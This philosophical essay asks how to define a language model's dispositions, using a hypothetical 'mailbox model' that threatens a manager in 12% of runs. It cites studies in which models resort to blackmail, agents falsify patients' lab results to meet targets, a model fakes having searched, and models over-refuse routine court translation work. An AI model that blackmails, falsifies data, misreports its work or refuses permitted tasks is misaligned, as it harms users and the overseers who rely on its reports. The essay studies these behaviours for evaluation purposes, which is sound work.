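Suppose two servers hold identical copies of the mailbox model's weights, but one runs at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 2. By Lewis's principle, the two copies of the weights have the same dispositions. The complete servers aren't duplicates, because their settings differ, so they can have different dispositions. Lewis can therefore say that raising the temperature made the system more disposed to produce "tell" without changing the weights.

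Lewis also discusses dispositions that two things have together. If he and a certain disc came together, the disc would cause him to have a sensation of yellow. He thinks that in simple cases it doesn't matter whether we ascribe a disposition to the disc, to him or to the pair. The choice starts to matter when only one of the two things changes, as when the operator adjusts the sampler and leaves the weights unchanged.

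Hájek rejects the principle. He argues that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He adds that Lewis cannot easily disagree, because Lewis analyses dispositions with counterfactuals, and whether a counterfactual is true depends partly on a thing's surroundings. On Hájek's view, the weights on the hotter server are themselves more disposed to produce "tell" than the identical weights on the cooler one.

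One might object that a match in a vacuum is still flammable. Hájek could accept this, just as he accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile. He only has to deny the explicit claim that the match, while in the vacuum, is disposed to light when struck.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jennifer McKitrick argues that some dispositions are extrinsic, with examples such as weight, visibility and vulnerability. A person weighs less on the Moon though their body stays the same. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, his front-door key loses its disposition to open his door if someone replaces the lock. The standard reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is. The encyclopedia nevertheless favors McKitrick's view, because this kind of reply is hard to apply to weight and vulnerability.

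Park (2017) disagrees in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*. He argues that his definition is simpler than McKitrick's and fits better with how both she and Lewis define intrinsic properties. He also appeals to the intuition that a thing would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed.

The intuition is less helpful for weights than for a glass. A universe that contained only a file of parameters would have no sampler and no temperature, so there would be no fact about how often the file produces "tell". It could still be true that if a machine ran these weights at a temperature of 1, it would produce "tell" 9% of the time in this context. This is like the reply about the key and its type of lock. McKitrick's examples better suit other claims, such as those about a deployed model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). If a company adds a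 filter that blocks jailbreaks, the deployed model becomes less vulnerable to them, although its weights are the same.

Hájek offers two ways to remove the ambiguity. One is to put the environment into the stimulus, so the claim is about what the match does when struck in air. The other is to attribute the disposition to the match and its environment together. That disposition might be intrinsic, he says, but it would no longer belong to the thing we had in mind. The first way works well for language models. Once the stimulus includes the temperature, Lewis and Hájek can agree that the weights on both servers are disposed to produce "tell" 9% of the time at a temperature of 1.

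The distinction also matters in practice, because an operator can make "tell" rarer either by lowering the temperature or by retraining the network. Suppose retraining lowers the logit for "tell" from 0 to −2 and leaves the others alone. Its probability falls to about 1.3% at a temperature of 1 and to 7.8% at 2. The retrained system at a temperature of 2 is still more likely to produce "tell" than the original at 0.5, which did so 1.6% of the time. Of these two products, a customer should worry more about the retrained one. But if the weights are going to be copied and run at settings nobody can foresee, the retraining matters more, because the temperature setting isn't copied with the weights.

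For this reason, the weights are the better default when people compare models or describe the effects of training, and the deployed system is the better default when they estimate harm to its users. Neither is the only correct bearer. (A model can also produce several characters, and some claims may really be about one of those.)

### Dice that follow a rule

So far we have treated the dart throws as random, but in practice a sampler usually gets its numbers from a pseudo-random generator. This is a program that starts from a number called a seed and computes a long series of numbers by a fixed rule. The series looks random, but the same seed always produces the same series.

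Simmons makes this explicit by treating the random number as an input. If $r$ is a number between 0 and 1, the next token is

$$w = \text{Sample}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{text so far}),\, r\big)$$

and nothing in this function is random. Put "help", "stop" and "tell" along the line in that order. At a temperature of 1, "help" covers the line up to 0.665 and "stop" covers it up to 0.910, so $r = 0.95$ gives "tell". At 0.5, the piece for "stop" runs up to 0.984, and the same $r$ gives "stop".

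SGLang, a program for running language models, lets users set a seed for each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this makes deterministic output possible even at temperatures above zero. If the engineer's 17th run ended in a threat, repeating it with the same seed would give the same threat. It then seems odd to say the run ever had a 12% chance of ending in one.

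Philosophers have long disputed whether a deterministic process can involve chance. Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world every chance is either 0 or 1. He thinks chance has to connect in the right way with things like possibility, causation and the laws of nature, and that values between 0 and 1 can't do so if the laws and the past already settle what happens. Given the 17th seed, the machine could only have produced a threat.

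Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, replies that sciences other than fundamental physics have probabilistic laws, such as the laws of inheritance in genetics, and would have them even in a deterministic world. He thinks the probabilities in these laws should count as chances because they play the same role. Similarly, the softmax probabilities predict what the mailbox model does across many runs, and knowing how the generator works doesn't improve those predictions unless one also knows the seed.

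The disagreement may matter less than it seems. *A subjectivist's guide to deterministic chance* points out that someone who denies deterministic chance can keep most ordinary claims by rephrasing them. They might say that roundabouts reduce the epistemic probability of accidents, meaning the probability given what someone knows. An engineer could likewise say that training reduces the epistemic probability of threats.

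The 12% is better read as a proportion of cases than as a claim about knowledge, which would make it depend on the engineer's ignorance. Suppose the generator accepts 32-bit seeds, of which there are about 4.3 billion, and the mailbox model responds to $x$ with a threat for about 515 million of them. The 12% is then a fact about the machine, and Schaffer could accept it without believing in deterministic chance. This is Manley and Wasserman's proportion account, with each fully specific case made up of a prompt and a seed. The number of seeds is finite, so the difficulty of comparing infinite sets doesn't arise.

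A pseudo-random generator also changes which of Hájek's two kinds of failure applies, because the prompt without its seed is an unspecific stimulus, like a blow that could land anywhere on the glass. Many servers take the seed from physical noise, which may introduce some real chance, but the proportion of seeds that lead to a threat stays the same.

If the operator fixed one seed for every request, the fixed point rule would make the seed part of the model. The app would then respond to the exact prompt $x$ with a threat every time or never, so the simple conditional analysis would give a definite answer. But adding a comma to an email could still change the outcome, and over many similar prompts the app might threaten people about as often as before. The response to $x$ would therefore be little evidence of how the app behaves in general.

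The weights are a poor replacement for the sampler's random number generator. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw samples from given distributions and found them unreliable across model families, sizes and prompt styles. Powerful models could convert a random seed supplied by the researchers into a suitable sample. Telling a model to do something in 12% of cases therefore does not reliably produce the same result as a sampler that chooses that action with probability 0.12.

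### Variation at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where greedy decoding should remove all chance. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported the results of giving Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

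The cause is how computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order of the additions inside a network can therefore change the logits slightly, which is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the main cause of the variation is batching, not processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same set of requests would always produce the same output, but users don't know what other people are asking at that moment, so each of them sees variation. After the company rewrote the calculations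 so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new version took 42 seconds on a speed test that the standard software completed in 26. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

Eighty different texts needn't mean 80 kinds of behaviour, and both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, but sometimes the differences affect accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. Calculating with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the rounding, almost eliminated the variation.

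*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this implementation randomness from the intentional randomness of a sampler. An operator can switch off the intentional kind by choosing greedy decoding. When the sampler is on, implementation randomness can also change the probabilities it draws from. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the token probabilities of four models while other prompts ran alongside. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. So even at a temperature of 1, the probabilities behind the mailbox model's 12% may shift slightly with server traffic.

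The model is hard to regard as a function from tokens to logits, because the same tokens can yield slightly different logits on a real server, and a mathematical function doesn't cause anything. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that, strictly speaking, particular machines do the computing, and they allow ascribing capabilities to a model on particular hardware. For dispositions, it seems best to treat "the weights" as shorthand for what any accurate implementation of them would do, within a margin for rounding. The margin doesn't matter for a difference as large as that between 12% and 96%, but it could matter for a greedy system in which "help" and "tell" are almost tied, because other users' requests might then determine which word a user sees.

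### Sampling without choosing

If a random number determines whether the model makes the threat, one might doubt that the threat reflects anything about the model. Keshet (2026) makes a similar argument in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, though his conclusion is about moral responsibility. He holds that an agent is responsible only if it can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own. This requires thoughts that have meaning for the agent itself, and he thinks the outputs of language models have meaning only because people interpret them. Sampling doesn't change this, he argues, because randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't give it an author.

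Even if all of this is right, it doesn't count against language models having dispositions. Glass and uranium have dispositions without choosing anything. Keshet's example of harm without responsibility is a person who injures someone during an epileptic seizure. That person may well be disposed to have seizures, and a doctor would want to know how often and under what conditions they happen. Keshet also describes language models as probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs, which is very nearly what a probabilistic disposition is.

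His argument does affect how people should word the manifestation. "Deceive" and "threaten" both arguably imply an intention. If language models have no intentions, as Keshet's view suggests, then the mailbox model never threatens anyone and can't be disposed to. It would still be disposed to write emails that a manager would read as threats, which it does in 12% of runs at the engineer's settings. An evaluator who uses the second description can measure the disposition without settling whether the model has intentions.

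## The most probable output as the disposition

On the modal view, a language model is disposed to respond to a prompt with its most probable output, the mode of the distribution. This is the simplest way to get a yes or no answer about whether the mailbox model, which makes threats in 12% of runs, is disposed to make them. It behaves well in the other 88%, so it would seem to be disposed to behave well, with the threats as exceptions.

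This view has several advantages. Barring ties, it gives one answer per prompt and requires no threshold. It also fits the simple conditional analysis, which *Finkish Dispositions* states in terms of the one response that a thing "would give". On Stalnaker's theory, nothing seemed to settle whether the model would threaten, but a defender of this view can reply that the probabilities settle it. The highest-scoring token is also the same at every temperature, so the mode seems to be a property of the weights in a way that the 12% figure is not.

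### Three things called the mode

"The most probable output" can mean the text produced by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding), the most probable whole text, or the most probable kind of behaviour.

All three can differ even in a tiny model. Suppose its emails are two tokens long. The first token is A with a probability of 60% or B with a probability of 40%. After A, ten continuations are equally probable. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90% and the other has 10%. Eight of the emails that start with A sort the mail, and the other two ask about the handover. The likely email that starts with B is a threat, and the unlikely one is gibberish.

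| Kind of email | Number of versions | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the mail (A) | 8 | 6% | 48% |
| Asks about the handover (A) | 2 | 6% | 12% |
| Threatens (B) | 1 | 36% | 36% |
| Gibberish (B) | 1 | 4% | 4% |

Greedy decoding picks A and then reaches a ten-way tie. If it breaks the tie by taking whichever token comes first in the vocabulary, it could easily produce a question about the handover. The most probable whole text is the threat, which is six times as probable as any email that starts with A. The most probable kind of behaviour is sorting the mail. So under the modal view, this model could have any of three dispositions, depending on what "output" means.

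The argument from temperature supports only the greedy choice. At a temperature of 0.1, the threat's probability drops to 1.7% and that of each email starting with A rises to 9.8%, so the most probable whole text changes. The most probable kind of reply can change too. If a model gives one threatening reply a probability of 40% and two harmless replies 30% each at a temperature of 1, a harmless reply is more likely, at 60% in total. At a temperature of 0.25, the threat is more likely, at 61%.

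Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable text in real systems. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a translation model. There are too many possible translations to check them all, but each extra token lowers a text's probability. Their program could therefore discard a partial translation, and all its continuations, once it was less probable than a complete translation already found. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences.

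### Probable but untypical

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows why the most probable text can be a bad guide to what a model typically writes. In 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. The probability of that sequence is $0.6^{100}$, or about 6.5 in $10^{23}$, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 8%. A typical series of tosses has roughly 60 heads, far fewer than the 100 in the most probable sequence.

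It is hard to use probabilities to settle what "would" happen. If the most probable sequence of outcomes is the one that would occur, then a coin biased toward heads would land heads every time in 100 tosses, which nobody believes. Aboulalaâ remarks that for a language model, high probability means "typical, not correct". The most probable long text may not even be typical.

Researchers found this problem in models much weaker than today's. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28% for human writing and 0.22% for plain sampling. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so a greedy system that started repeating itself tended to continue.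 The researchers suspect that human writing is never maximally probable, because people avoid stating the obvious.

Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search found that the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. They blamed the model, which they thought had a built-in bias towards short texts. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, mostly blamed the practice of looking for the mode, the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from their own models. Among sentences similar to the training data, between 7.2% and 29.1% had an empty translation at least once, depending on the languages. For those sentences, it appeared only about 1.2 times in 1,000. They called the mode "essentially arbitrary" and recommended judging a model by its whole distribution. As they note, picking the mode amounts to giving a translation full credit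 for matching the expected text exactly and no credit for anything else. But someone asking whether a model is disposed to threaten people rarely cares about the exact wording of the threat.

Better training wouldn't necessarily remove bad modes. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) illustrates this with an invented case in which a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad texts instead. Because the probability is split among so many good abstracts, a bad text becomes the mode once bad texts make up more than about 8 in $10^{30}$ of the data. A model that learned this distribution perfectly could therefore have a terrible mode and almost never write it.

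The mode can also make a model look better than it usually behaves. In another of their examples, each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of containing a spelling error. The most probable story has no errors, since every word is more likely to be right than wrong. The average story has ten errors, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes 100 steps and has an independent 10% chance of telling a small lie at each one. Its most probable run is completely honest, but almost all of its runs contain at least one lie.

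### Grouping outputs by kind

These results are much less of a problem for the most probable kind of behaviour. If we group the coin sequences by their number of heads, the most probable number is 60, which is also typical. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) shows another benefit of grouping with a medical example. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. One prompt might give these phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, while an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the probability of the urgent meaning is 0.60 both times.

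However, the mode depends on how someone chooses the groups. The engineer could divide the mailbox model's harmless replies into eight kinds, such as archiving newsletters and answering invitations. If each has a probability of 11%, threats, at 12%, are the most probable kind of behaviour.

Comparing threats with everything else avoids this problem, but the mode is then whichever side has more than half of the probability, so the modal view becomes the "would probably" analysis, with the same unexplained threshold of one half. The view also no longer gives one answer per prompt. If a model sorts the mail in 45% of runs, asks about the handover in 43% and makes a threat in 12%, each of these is less probable than its absence. The model would therefore be disposed not to sort, not to ask and not to threaten, even though it does one of them in every run.

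### Chat models after post-training

The modal view is more plausible for chat models, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer outputs. Researchers call this mode collapse. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how it can happen when developers reward a model for preferred responses and penalise it for moving away from the original, or base, model. The ideal result of such training is

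$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by only 0.1, the better-rewarded one ends up with 73% when $\beta$ is 10 and 99.3% when $\beta$ is 50. A slight majority among the people who rate the responses can therefore become near-unanimity in the model.

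The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. When trained on the favoured answers, the models soon chose that side on nearly all the held-out questions. A model counted as choosing a side if that side had the higher probability, so 51% and 99% counted the same. The experiment therefore shows that the mode moved on nearly every question, but not how narrow the distributions became.

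Other work measures the narrowing more directly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that after post-training, the outputs of larger models vary less in meaning than those of smaller models, the reverse of the pattern in base models. According to the literature review in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), raising the temperature can't restore the variety that training removes. The same review cites a finding that models trained on human preferences retain more variety among their high-quality outputs, so some of the lost variety may have been among bad answers.

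Post-training also seems to make the most probable text more sensible. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of the base version of LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%, generally when the instructions were open-ended. Degenerate text hasn't disappeared, though. *DharmaOCR* (2026), on small models that read text from images, still treats repetition loops as a problem and argues that the decoding method isn't the only cause.

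If a distribution is narrow enough, one greedy run can stand in for many samples. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) tests which next tokens still allow a valid answer by completing the text greedily after each candidate token. Repeating the test with ten sampled completions per token hardly changed the overall results. This is good evidence for using greedy runs to estimate something common, such as whether a completion is valid, but weaker evidence about rare behaviour. *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that greedy tests systematically underestimate the risk of rare but dangerous outputs, which appear only when testers draw many samples and vary the prompts. On a single prompt, a greedy test can only give a rate of 0% or 100%, so it could not have found the 12% rate.

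Post-training also does not make every behaviour nearly certain or nearly impossible. GPT-4o, a chat model, resorted to blackmail in 15% of runs in Anthropic's test.

### Whether rare outputs are slips

A defender of the modal view could dismiss the 12 threats as slips. People who understand addition sometimes forget to carry a digit, and we don't usually conclude that they were following a different rule.

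Some language model errors do look like this. *Control the Temperature* (2025) examines solutions to maths problems that are correct under greedy decoding. At some points where the next token is a number, choosing any but the most probable token tends to make the final answer wrong, so a random draw can spoil a solution the model would otherwise have got right. But the model also tends to spread its probability widely at these points, so the errors are not just rare departures from a near-certain choice.

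Saul Kripke raised a general difficulty for this defence in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. He asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", and not some odd rule that agrees with addition on every sum they have done so far. He objected to the natural answer, that they are disposed to give the correct sums, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone answers 456 when asked for 189 plus 277 (the sum is 466), their dispositions seem to fit an odd rule on which 456 is correct, so the dispositions alone don't show that the answer was a mistake.

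Handfield and Bird point out in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that this objection relies on the simple conditional analysis. C. B. Martin and John Heil had used that weakness to argue that the person keeps the disposition to answer correctly while something interferes with it. Handfield and Bird accept this when the interference comes from outside, such as a sudden loud noise, but not when it is a lasting feature of the person. They compare two men who can drink milk comfortably. Joon is lactose intolerant and adds the enzyme lactase to his milk, while Jim's body produces lactase naturally. It would be absurd to say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but has a built-in remedy. By the same reasoning, a person whose poor memory always makes them get long sums wrong has no disposition to get those sums right.

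The threats seem to have a lasting, internal source of this kind. The weights give threats a probability of 0.12 every time the model receives $x$, and nothing unusual has to happen for one to occur. One could blame the sampler as an outside disturbance, but the same sampler would almost never produce a threat from weights that gave threats a probability of one in a million. The threats may also depend on the subject of the emails. In Anthropic's simulations, no model misbehaved in the control condition, where purely random slips should have turned up as well. (Human slips depend on conditions too, since people make more of them in long sums, so this isn't decisive.)

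Even if Handfield and Bird's argument is right, the mailbox model may still have some disposition to behave well. They assume that the dispositions in question are deterministic, and they find it much less implausible that a thing could have two probabilistic dispositions with incompatible manifestations. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out Hájek's combination of a weak disposition to do something and a strong disposition not to do it.

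They also describe what they call the privileging problem. If a person is disposed to answer 466 and also disposed to answer 456, something has to determine which disposition counts. The modal view would choose the more probable answer, but frequency is a poor test of whether an answer is a mistake. Most people who try to add two twenty-digit numbers in their heads will get an answer that is a mistake because it isn't the sum. For the mailbox model, the standard of correctness would have to come from somewhere else, such as the developer's aims. By that standard, Claude Opus 4's blackmail was a mistake too, even though it occurred in 96% of runs.

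### The verdict on the mailbox model

If outputs fall into two kinds, threats and everything else, the modal view implies that the mailbox model is disposed to behave well. The 12% doesn't determine the other two modes, the greedy email and the most probable whole text. The greedy email could still be a threat. In the two-token example, the greedy email belonged to a kind with a probability of only 12%. The most probable whole text could be a one-line reply or nothing.

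The two-kind verdict is good enough for some purposes. It is the best guess about a single run, and it describes Claude Opus 4 fairly well, since only 4% of that model's runs went the other way. If a product always uses greedy decoding, its users will see the greedy output, except when two tokens are almost tied.

But this view leaves out how probable the mode is. Dixon compares a model that gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01 with one that gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both have the same mode, but the first will give a different answer almost half the time. The view also leaves out how easily a change of prompt can shift the mode. Dierking and colleagues note that a model can favour one side by default and still argue for the other when asked, but in their experiments further training made the models progressively worse at arguing for the other side. Two models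 with the same default answer can therefore respond very differently to the same instruction.

The modal view also misdescribes the effects of safety training. On this view, lowering the rate of threats from 51% to 49% would reverse the model's disposition, but lowering it from 49% to 1% would leave it unchanged. Kutasov and colleagues reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 3%, yet on the modal view its disposition would not have changed on any test where it originally misbehaved less than half the time.

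## The average over outputs as the disposition

On the averaging view, a model's disposition to do something is how often, or how badly, it does it on average. Claude Sonnet 4's rates of misbehaviour before and after training are averages, so they are the right kind of number for a disposition on this view. Likewise, the mailbox model is disposed to threaten people to degree 0.12, and nobody has to decide whether 12% is enough to count as having the disposition.

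### The scoring function and the prompt distribution

Texts have no average. There is nothing halfway between a threat and a polite question about the handover. Numbers do have one, so the view needs a scoring function $f$ that assigns a number to each output. The expected rate is the average of $f(y)$ over the outputs $y$ that the model might give to a prompt $x$, and over prompts from a stated distribution $D$:

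$$R(f, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\,[f(y)] = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, f(y)$$

If $f$ is 1 when the output is a threat and 0 otherwise, and $D$ contains only the mailbox prompt, then $R$ is 0.12. The model and its sampler settings determine $P(y \mid x)$, but the evaluator chooses $f$ and $D$.

The choice of $f$ can reverse a ranking. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 40 office tasks, each with a target that was easiest to meet by cheating. In one task, an agent has to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can edit the others' lab results. Other language models rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and a run counted as misaligned at 3 or above. GPT-5.5 looks worse by the share of misaligned runs,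 with 21.2% against 16.2% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama looks much worse by average severity, with 1.68 against 0.71 for GPT-5.5, even though the runs and the judges were the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark with similar cutoffs, describes them as "design choices rather than properties of the phenomenon itself".

The choice of $D$ matters just as much. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate and summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings, which is routine work at the country's supreme court. Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of the translations when four target languages were weighted equally, but 13.6% of those into French and 1.9% of those into German. An office that translates only into French would see about seven times as many refusals as one that translates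 only into German. These figures apply only to unusually grim material, because the researchers kept the 100 most severe of 648 passages, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

### Degrees, comparisons and forecasts

Once $f$ and $D$ are fixed, this view has clear advantages over the modal view. A small change in the rate is a small change in the disposition, whereas under the modal view the disposition reverses when the rate crosses one half. Models can also be compared without a threshold. Most usefully, if $f$ is yes or no, the expected number of incidents in $n$ requests from $D$ is $n \times R$.

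OpenAI tested this kind of prediction on real products in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates of each with the rates after release. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

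That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, a forecast of no change from the previous model did about as well overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test environment and the real one, so it isn't evidence against averaging itself.

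### Two models with the same average

Suppose there are 100 prompts, all equally common. Model A misbehaves 1% of the time on each of them. Model B always misbehaves on one prompt and never on the other 99. Both have an expected rate of 1%. If 10,000 requests are drawn independently from the 100 prompts, each model should produce about 100 incidents, and every possible total is as likely for A as for B.

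The two models differ when the same prompt is repeated. If someone runs one prompt 100 times, the probability that A misbehaves at least once is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, whichever prompt it is. For B, the probability is 1 on the bad prompt and 0 on any other. Now suppose a company picks one of the 100 prompts at random, builds a product around it and sends it 10,000 times. With A, the company should expect around 100 incidents. With B, it has a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 10,000. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but an insurer would treat the two models differently because the number of incidents varies much more with B.

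A and B also respond differently when the mix of prompts changes. If the bad prompt rises from 1% of requests to 10%, B's rate rises to 10%, while A's stays at 1%. If the operator blocks that prompt, B never misbehaves, but A's rate stays at 1% unless the operator blocks every prompt.

Hájek's two reasons why a disposition might not show itself fit these two models well. A behaves well on any given run by chance, whereas B's behaviour depends on which prompt it receives. B resembles the concrete block with one weak corner, which nobody would call fragile. A seems to have a weak disposition to misbehave across all of these prompts, and B a very strong disposition to misbehave on one of them. But the expected rate is 1% for both models, and the proportion account also gives 1% for both if each case includes the outcome of the chance process.

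One remedy is to report other summaries of the per-prompt rates. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. The paper looks at the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts and at the share of prompts above a threshold. Both measures distinguish A from B.

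| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate, all prompts equally common | 1% | 1% |
| Highest rate on any prompt | 1% | 100% |
| Share of prompts with a rate above 50% | 0% | 1% |
| At least one incident in 100 runs of one prompt | 63% | 100% or 0% |
| Expected rate if the bad prompt is 10% of traffic | 1% | 10% |

Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in Anthropic's models often came from the few prompts most likely to produce a harmful output. But small probabilities spread over many prompts could also add up to a high chance of at least one harmful output.

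### Variance within and between prompts

The law of total variance puts the difference between A and B into one equation:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid x)]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_x(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x])}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

The within-prompt part measures how much the score varies when the same prompt runs again. The between-prompt part measures how far the prompts' own averages lie from one another. For a yes-or-no score with rate $p$ on a prompt, the variance on that prompt is $p(1-p)$. Model A therefore has a within-prompt variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$ and a between-prompt variance of 0. Model B gives the same result every time on any one prompt, so its within-prompt variance is 0. Its between-prompt variance is

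$$\frac{1 \times (1 - 0.01)^2 + 99 \times (0 - 0.01)^2}{100} = 0.0099$$

The two models thus have the same average and the same total variance, and differ only in how that variance is split between and within prompts. An evaluator who draws prompts at random and runs each draw once can't tell the models apart, no matter how many draws they make, unless they check which prompts the failures came from. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the between-prompt share of the total variance, called the intraclass correlation, which is 0 for A and 1 for B.

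Statisticians who work on AI evaluation usually treat both the within-prompt and the between-prompt variance as noise in a benchmark score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, point out that running each prompt $K$ times divides the within-prompt variance by $K$ and leaves the between-prompt variance unchanged. But the split between the two is itself informative to someone who wants to know what a model is disposed to do.

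Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because this can move variance from one part to the other and change the average. Suppose each of A's failures depends on the choice of a single token. A test at temperature zero (greedy decoding) would give A a misbehavior rate of 0%, because the bad token is never the most probable one, and B a rate of 1%, because B would still misbehave on its one prompt.

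*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly splits a model's errors into bias, the tendency to make one particular error, and variance, or inconsistency. If good behaviour counts as 0 and misbehaviour as 1, the average squared error is 0.01 for both models, but about 99% of A's error is variance, while all of B's is bias. The paper associates biased failures with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and compares failures from variance to industrial accidents. B fits the first description poorly. It always misbehaves on its bad prompt, but a failure on one prompt in 100 could come from a quirk of wording and is weak evidence of any objective.

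Real models fall between A and B. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model classified each reply as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 79.3%. But at a temperature of 1, the classification changed between seeds for 12.6% of the requests to Gemma and 23.6% of those to Llama, so Llama is somewhat more like A. Part of this instability comes from the judging model, which doesn't always classify the same reply the same way.

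We can work out the split from the reported results of the Swiss court test, in which Wuhrmann and colleagues ran each prompt three times on each of five models and counted how many runs contained a refusal or an unrequested warning about the content.

| Runs with a refusal or warning | Share of prompt-model pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 81.1% |
| 1 of 3 | 8.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 4.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 6.0% |

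The pooled rate is about 11.9%. If every pair had that rate, as with model A, only about 0.2% would have reacted in all three runs. If each pair always or never reacted, as with model B, none would have reacted in just one or two runs. Wuhrmann and colleagues put the within-prompt share of the variance at 27%. That is probably too low, because the results of three runs lie closer to their own average than to the prompt's true rate. The standard correction raises it to about 41%. Some of the remaining variance reflects differences between the five models, one of which never refused or added a warning.

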